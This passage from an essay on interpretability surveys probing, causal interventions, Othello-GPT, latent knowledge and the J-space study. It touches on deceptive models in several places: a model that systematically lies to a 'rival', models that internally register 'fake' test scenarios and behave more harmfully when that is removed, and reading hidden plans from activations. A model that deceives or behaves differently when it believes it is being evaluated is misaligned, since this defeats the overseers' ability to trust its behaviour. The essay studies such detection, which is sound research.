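| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
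| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes found both broad parts of speech and phrase boundaries in BERT, but deleting parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting phrase boundaries did not lower it. The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because removing them required deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the effect of deletion.

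In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start and end lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. These effects are small, but they suggest that a network may use a piece of information in one task and not in another.

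Deletion can also cause damage unrelated to the property. A more convincing test changes what the activations encode and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested a small language model called Othello-GPT, which was trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only moves, not boards. The researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell whether the square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that non-linear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained model and 26.2% on the same model with random weights. When the researchers altered the activations to encode a different board, the model's choice of moves changed too.

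Linear probes did little better than chance, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, in a simple form that a linear probe can read. The earlier probes had failed because they were trained to identify colours, which requires combining the piece's owner with whose turn it is. This combination is an exclusive-or, the operation that the linear predictors in the example of the two slips couldn't perform. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's predicted moves with a simple linear edit to its internal board.

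The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows only that somebody could reconstruct a model of the world from a capable agent's choices. In Othello-GPT, researchers found a model inside the network and showed that the network's moves depended on that model.

### Facts a model can recognise but not state

For Flint's deceptive program, the important cases are those in which a network's output doesn't reveal what its activations contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. A model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher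 than the wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

They compared scores based on the model's output, such as how likely it was to call an answer true, with those of a linear probe trained on other questions. For every model and type of question, the probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output-based score. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

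Gekhman and colleagues use "perfect knowledge" to mean a perfect ranking of answers, which doesn't require the probe to give the correct ones a high probability. In their example, Gemma usually answered that BMW makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The probe ranked the two correct answers first, but gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo" 8%. The method also has to supply an answer before the probe can recognise it, so the information is available for checking answers but not for producing them, as in Elga and Rayo's word puzzle.

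*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests recall without a probe. It gives the model only the first token of the right answer, so the model has to supply the rest. It compares this with giving the model the start of an equally likely wrong answer. It also cites a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which found that recall limits frontier models more than storage does, so the gap between what models store and what they can recall isn't confined to small models.

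The probe might also be measuring just how hard the question is, rather than the model's own knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model given the same question. Where the two models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage on factual questions but none in mathematical reasoning. So the probes seem to detect something specific to the model, at least for facts.

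The probe may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. If it recalls a misleading association, its activations look much like those behind a correct answer. The BMW answer may be an error of this kind. If so, the two kinds of activations can sometimes be told apart, because the probe ranked BMW below Volvo.

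### Decodable directions with little effect

Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the direction that their probe found. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test by pushing activations along two directions, one associated with refusing to answer and one with being correct. Pushing along the first changed whether the models began to refuse. Pushing either way along the second had similar effects and changed only a handful of borderline answers, with no sign that it gave the models knowledge. The samples were small, with 30 questions in each group for refusal.

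Other recent experiments have found the same kind of gap:

- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that process the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer although probes could recover little about the count.
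- *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features. Deleting the features that matched the probe's direction most closely changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as deleting features chosen partly by how active they were, which changed it in 17.6% of cases.
- *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) deleted directions that predict when a model will give up its answer. Directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the first was clearly better than chance. One with a score of 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.
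- *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a direction that shows whether a name has appeared before, and tested whether it made a small model do worse than chance on a forced choice. Deleting it should then have helped, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%.

The last result shows why the sign of an effect matters. The direction affected the output, but not in the way the hypothesis predicted.

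These experiments refute the claim that a network uses whatever a probe can decode. Somebody who thinks that decodability is enough for knowledge could accept this and compare a direction the network doesn't use to the unused chart that sank with the ship. The comparison is fair, except that the ship's crew could have read the chart. If nothing later in the network responds to a direction, only a researcher with a probe can read it. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among a model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. The researchers could therefore use information in the network, but it remains open whether the network could have used it.

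### What a failed intervention leaves open

A network can also use a representation even when removing it has no effect. Suppose a network stores a fact twice, as $a$ and $b$, which are both $+1$ if the harbour is in the east and both $-1$ if it is in the west. The network steers by the sign of $a+b$. Setting either to zero leaves the course unchanged, although the network uses both. Only setting both to zero shows that it depends on the fact.

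Real networks seem to store the same information more than once. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a single direction changed the language a model wrote in, but deleting that direction didn't fully suppress the language. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that deleting a single feature rarely changed behaviour that the researchers already knew was tied to it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore rejects deleting one direction as a test of whether a network needs some information. Elazar and colleagues' method is a better test because it repeats the deletion until linear probes fail, but a copy stored in non-linear form could survive.

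Adding a direction avoids the problem of spare copies, but an effect shows only that the network can respond to that direction, not that it normally does. Similarly, a helmsman who has been steering by the stars may change course when handed a chart. A large enough addition may also put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that never answered truthfully when dealing with a "rival", although a linear probe could recover the truth from its activations every time. Adding small amounts of the probe's direction had no consistent effect in 1,000 trials. But if each question had two possible answers, the model must have used the truth to be wrong every time. The failed intervention is then evidence only about that direction, at that layer and strength. The test could also detect only an increase in truthful answers, because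 the model's rate was already zero.

### Concepts a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that a network can hold the same fact in several forms with different uses. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to separate what a model can put into words from everything else in its activations. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which also published the paper.

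Their method finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text. The matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

records how a small change there affects the final layer at the same or a later position, averaged over positions in 1,000 texts. The model turns its final activations into a score for each word, so $J_\ell$ gives the direction at layer $\ell$ that makes each word more likely. Averaging picks out directions that make the model inclined to say a word in general, and not just in one sentence. The authors call combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

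The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. In one test, the model chose an item in a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped part of that item's representation for another item's. Swapping the inside part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

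This result is partly built into the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The tests of silent reasoning are more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8 without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6. For 90 questions of this type, they also built probes for the unspoken step without using the J-space. Swapping the part of the probe inside the J-space produced the answer that matched the swap in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

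Further tests compared the model's reports with its behavior. In one, the model was given eight passages that didn't name the language they were written in. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" could be decoded from the J-space in all of these tasks, but it affected the model's output in only some of them.

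The model continued the text in Spanish, so it must have used the passage's language in some form other than the idle item. The idle item was one copy of the fact, just as a captain who knows the way home by heart might also have a chart that he consults only when a passenger asks.

A test with eleven passages found a similar pattern for line length. The model broke its lines at about the right column, although no number appeared in the J-space and swapping numbers there made no difference. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number did appear, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model used information about length while writing, but a version it could report appeared only when it was asked.

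The J-space can also contain concepts that are absent from a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" there during evaluations of models, and deleting them sometimes revealed harmful behaviour. This is close to what Flint hoped to learn by looking inside a program instead of asking it. But the method finds only concepts that match single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues expect it to miss part of what a model can report. An empty readout therefore isn't evidence that a model has no plan. *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model, but not the main experiments.

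### Criteria for representation and belief

Philosophers have tried to say which of these findings would show that a network represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. Relative to a task, a pattern of activations represents a property if

1. it carries information about the property,
2. the network uses that information to do the task, and
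3. the pattern can misrepresent the property.

Experiments can test correspondence, usable information and action to some extent. Probes with controls test the first, and deleting the information tests the second. To test the third, researchers can make the activations encode something false and see whether the network makes the mistake that would follow. For example, it might answer that a spider has six legs, as an ant does, or choose Othello moves that suit the falsely encoded board instead of the actual one. This improves on the case of the rabbit that freezes at a stuffed dog, where nobody could say whether the rabbit had made an error.

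*Representation in large language models* objects to tying representation to a task, because the same activations would then represent a property in one task but not in another. In the Spanish passages, for example, the word in the J-space would represent the language when the model names an author but not when it continues the text. That seems right as an account of what information the network uses, but it is too strict as an account of what information the network has available. The paper also questions the third criterion, since a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a system succeed.

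Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more, because they want to know when a network has something like beliefs. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy, meaning that it is mostly right where the model should be in a position to know;
- coherence, so that a statement and its negation, for example, don't both come out as probable;
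- uniformity, meaning that the same representation works across different subjects; and
- use, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on it.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. A probe may be accurate only on the kind of statements it was trained on, and many directions can be coherent by chance. Researchers can test all four criteria, but they can test accuracy only where they already know the answers. They would have to rely on uniformity to apply a probe to information the network has and they don't.

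By these standards, the evidence for hidden facts is incomplete. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe that was fairly accurate and worked for four kinds of fact. But they didn't test use or coherence. They could have tested coherence by checking whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe fitted only to conversations with an "ally" failed completely on conversations with a rival, while one fitted to both kinds was always right. A probe can therefore fail the test of uniformity because of the examples it was trained on, even if the network has a representation that works in both settings.

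Researchers would learn little about the vacuum cleaner from any of these tests if they ran them only while it cleaned carpets. Deleting its model of human psychology would probably leave its cleaning unchanged, just as swapping numbers left Sonnet's line breaks unchanged until somebody asked for a count. To find out whether the controls could use the model, researchers would have to alter it while the network is in simulated situations where it matters what people will do.
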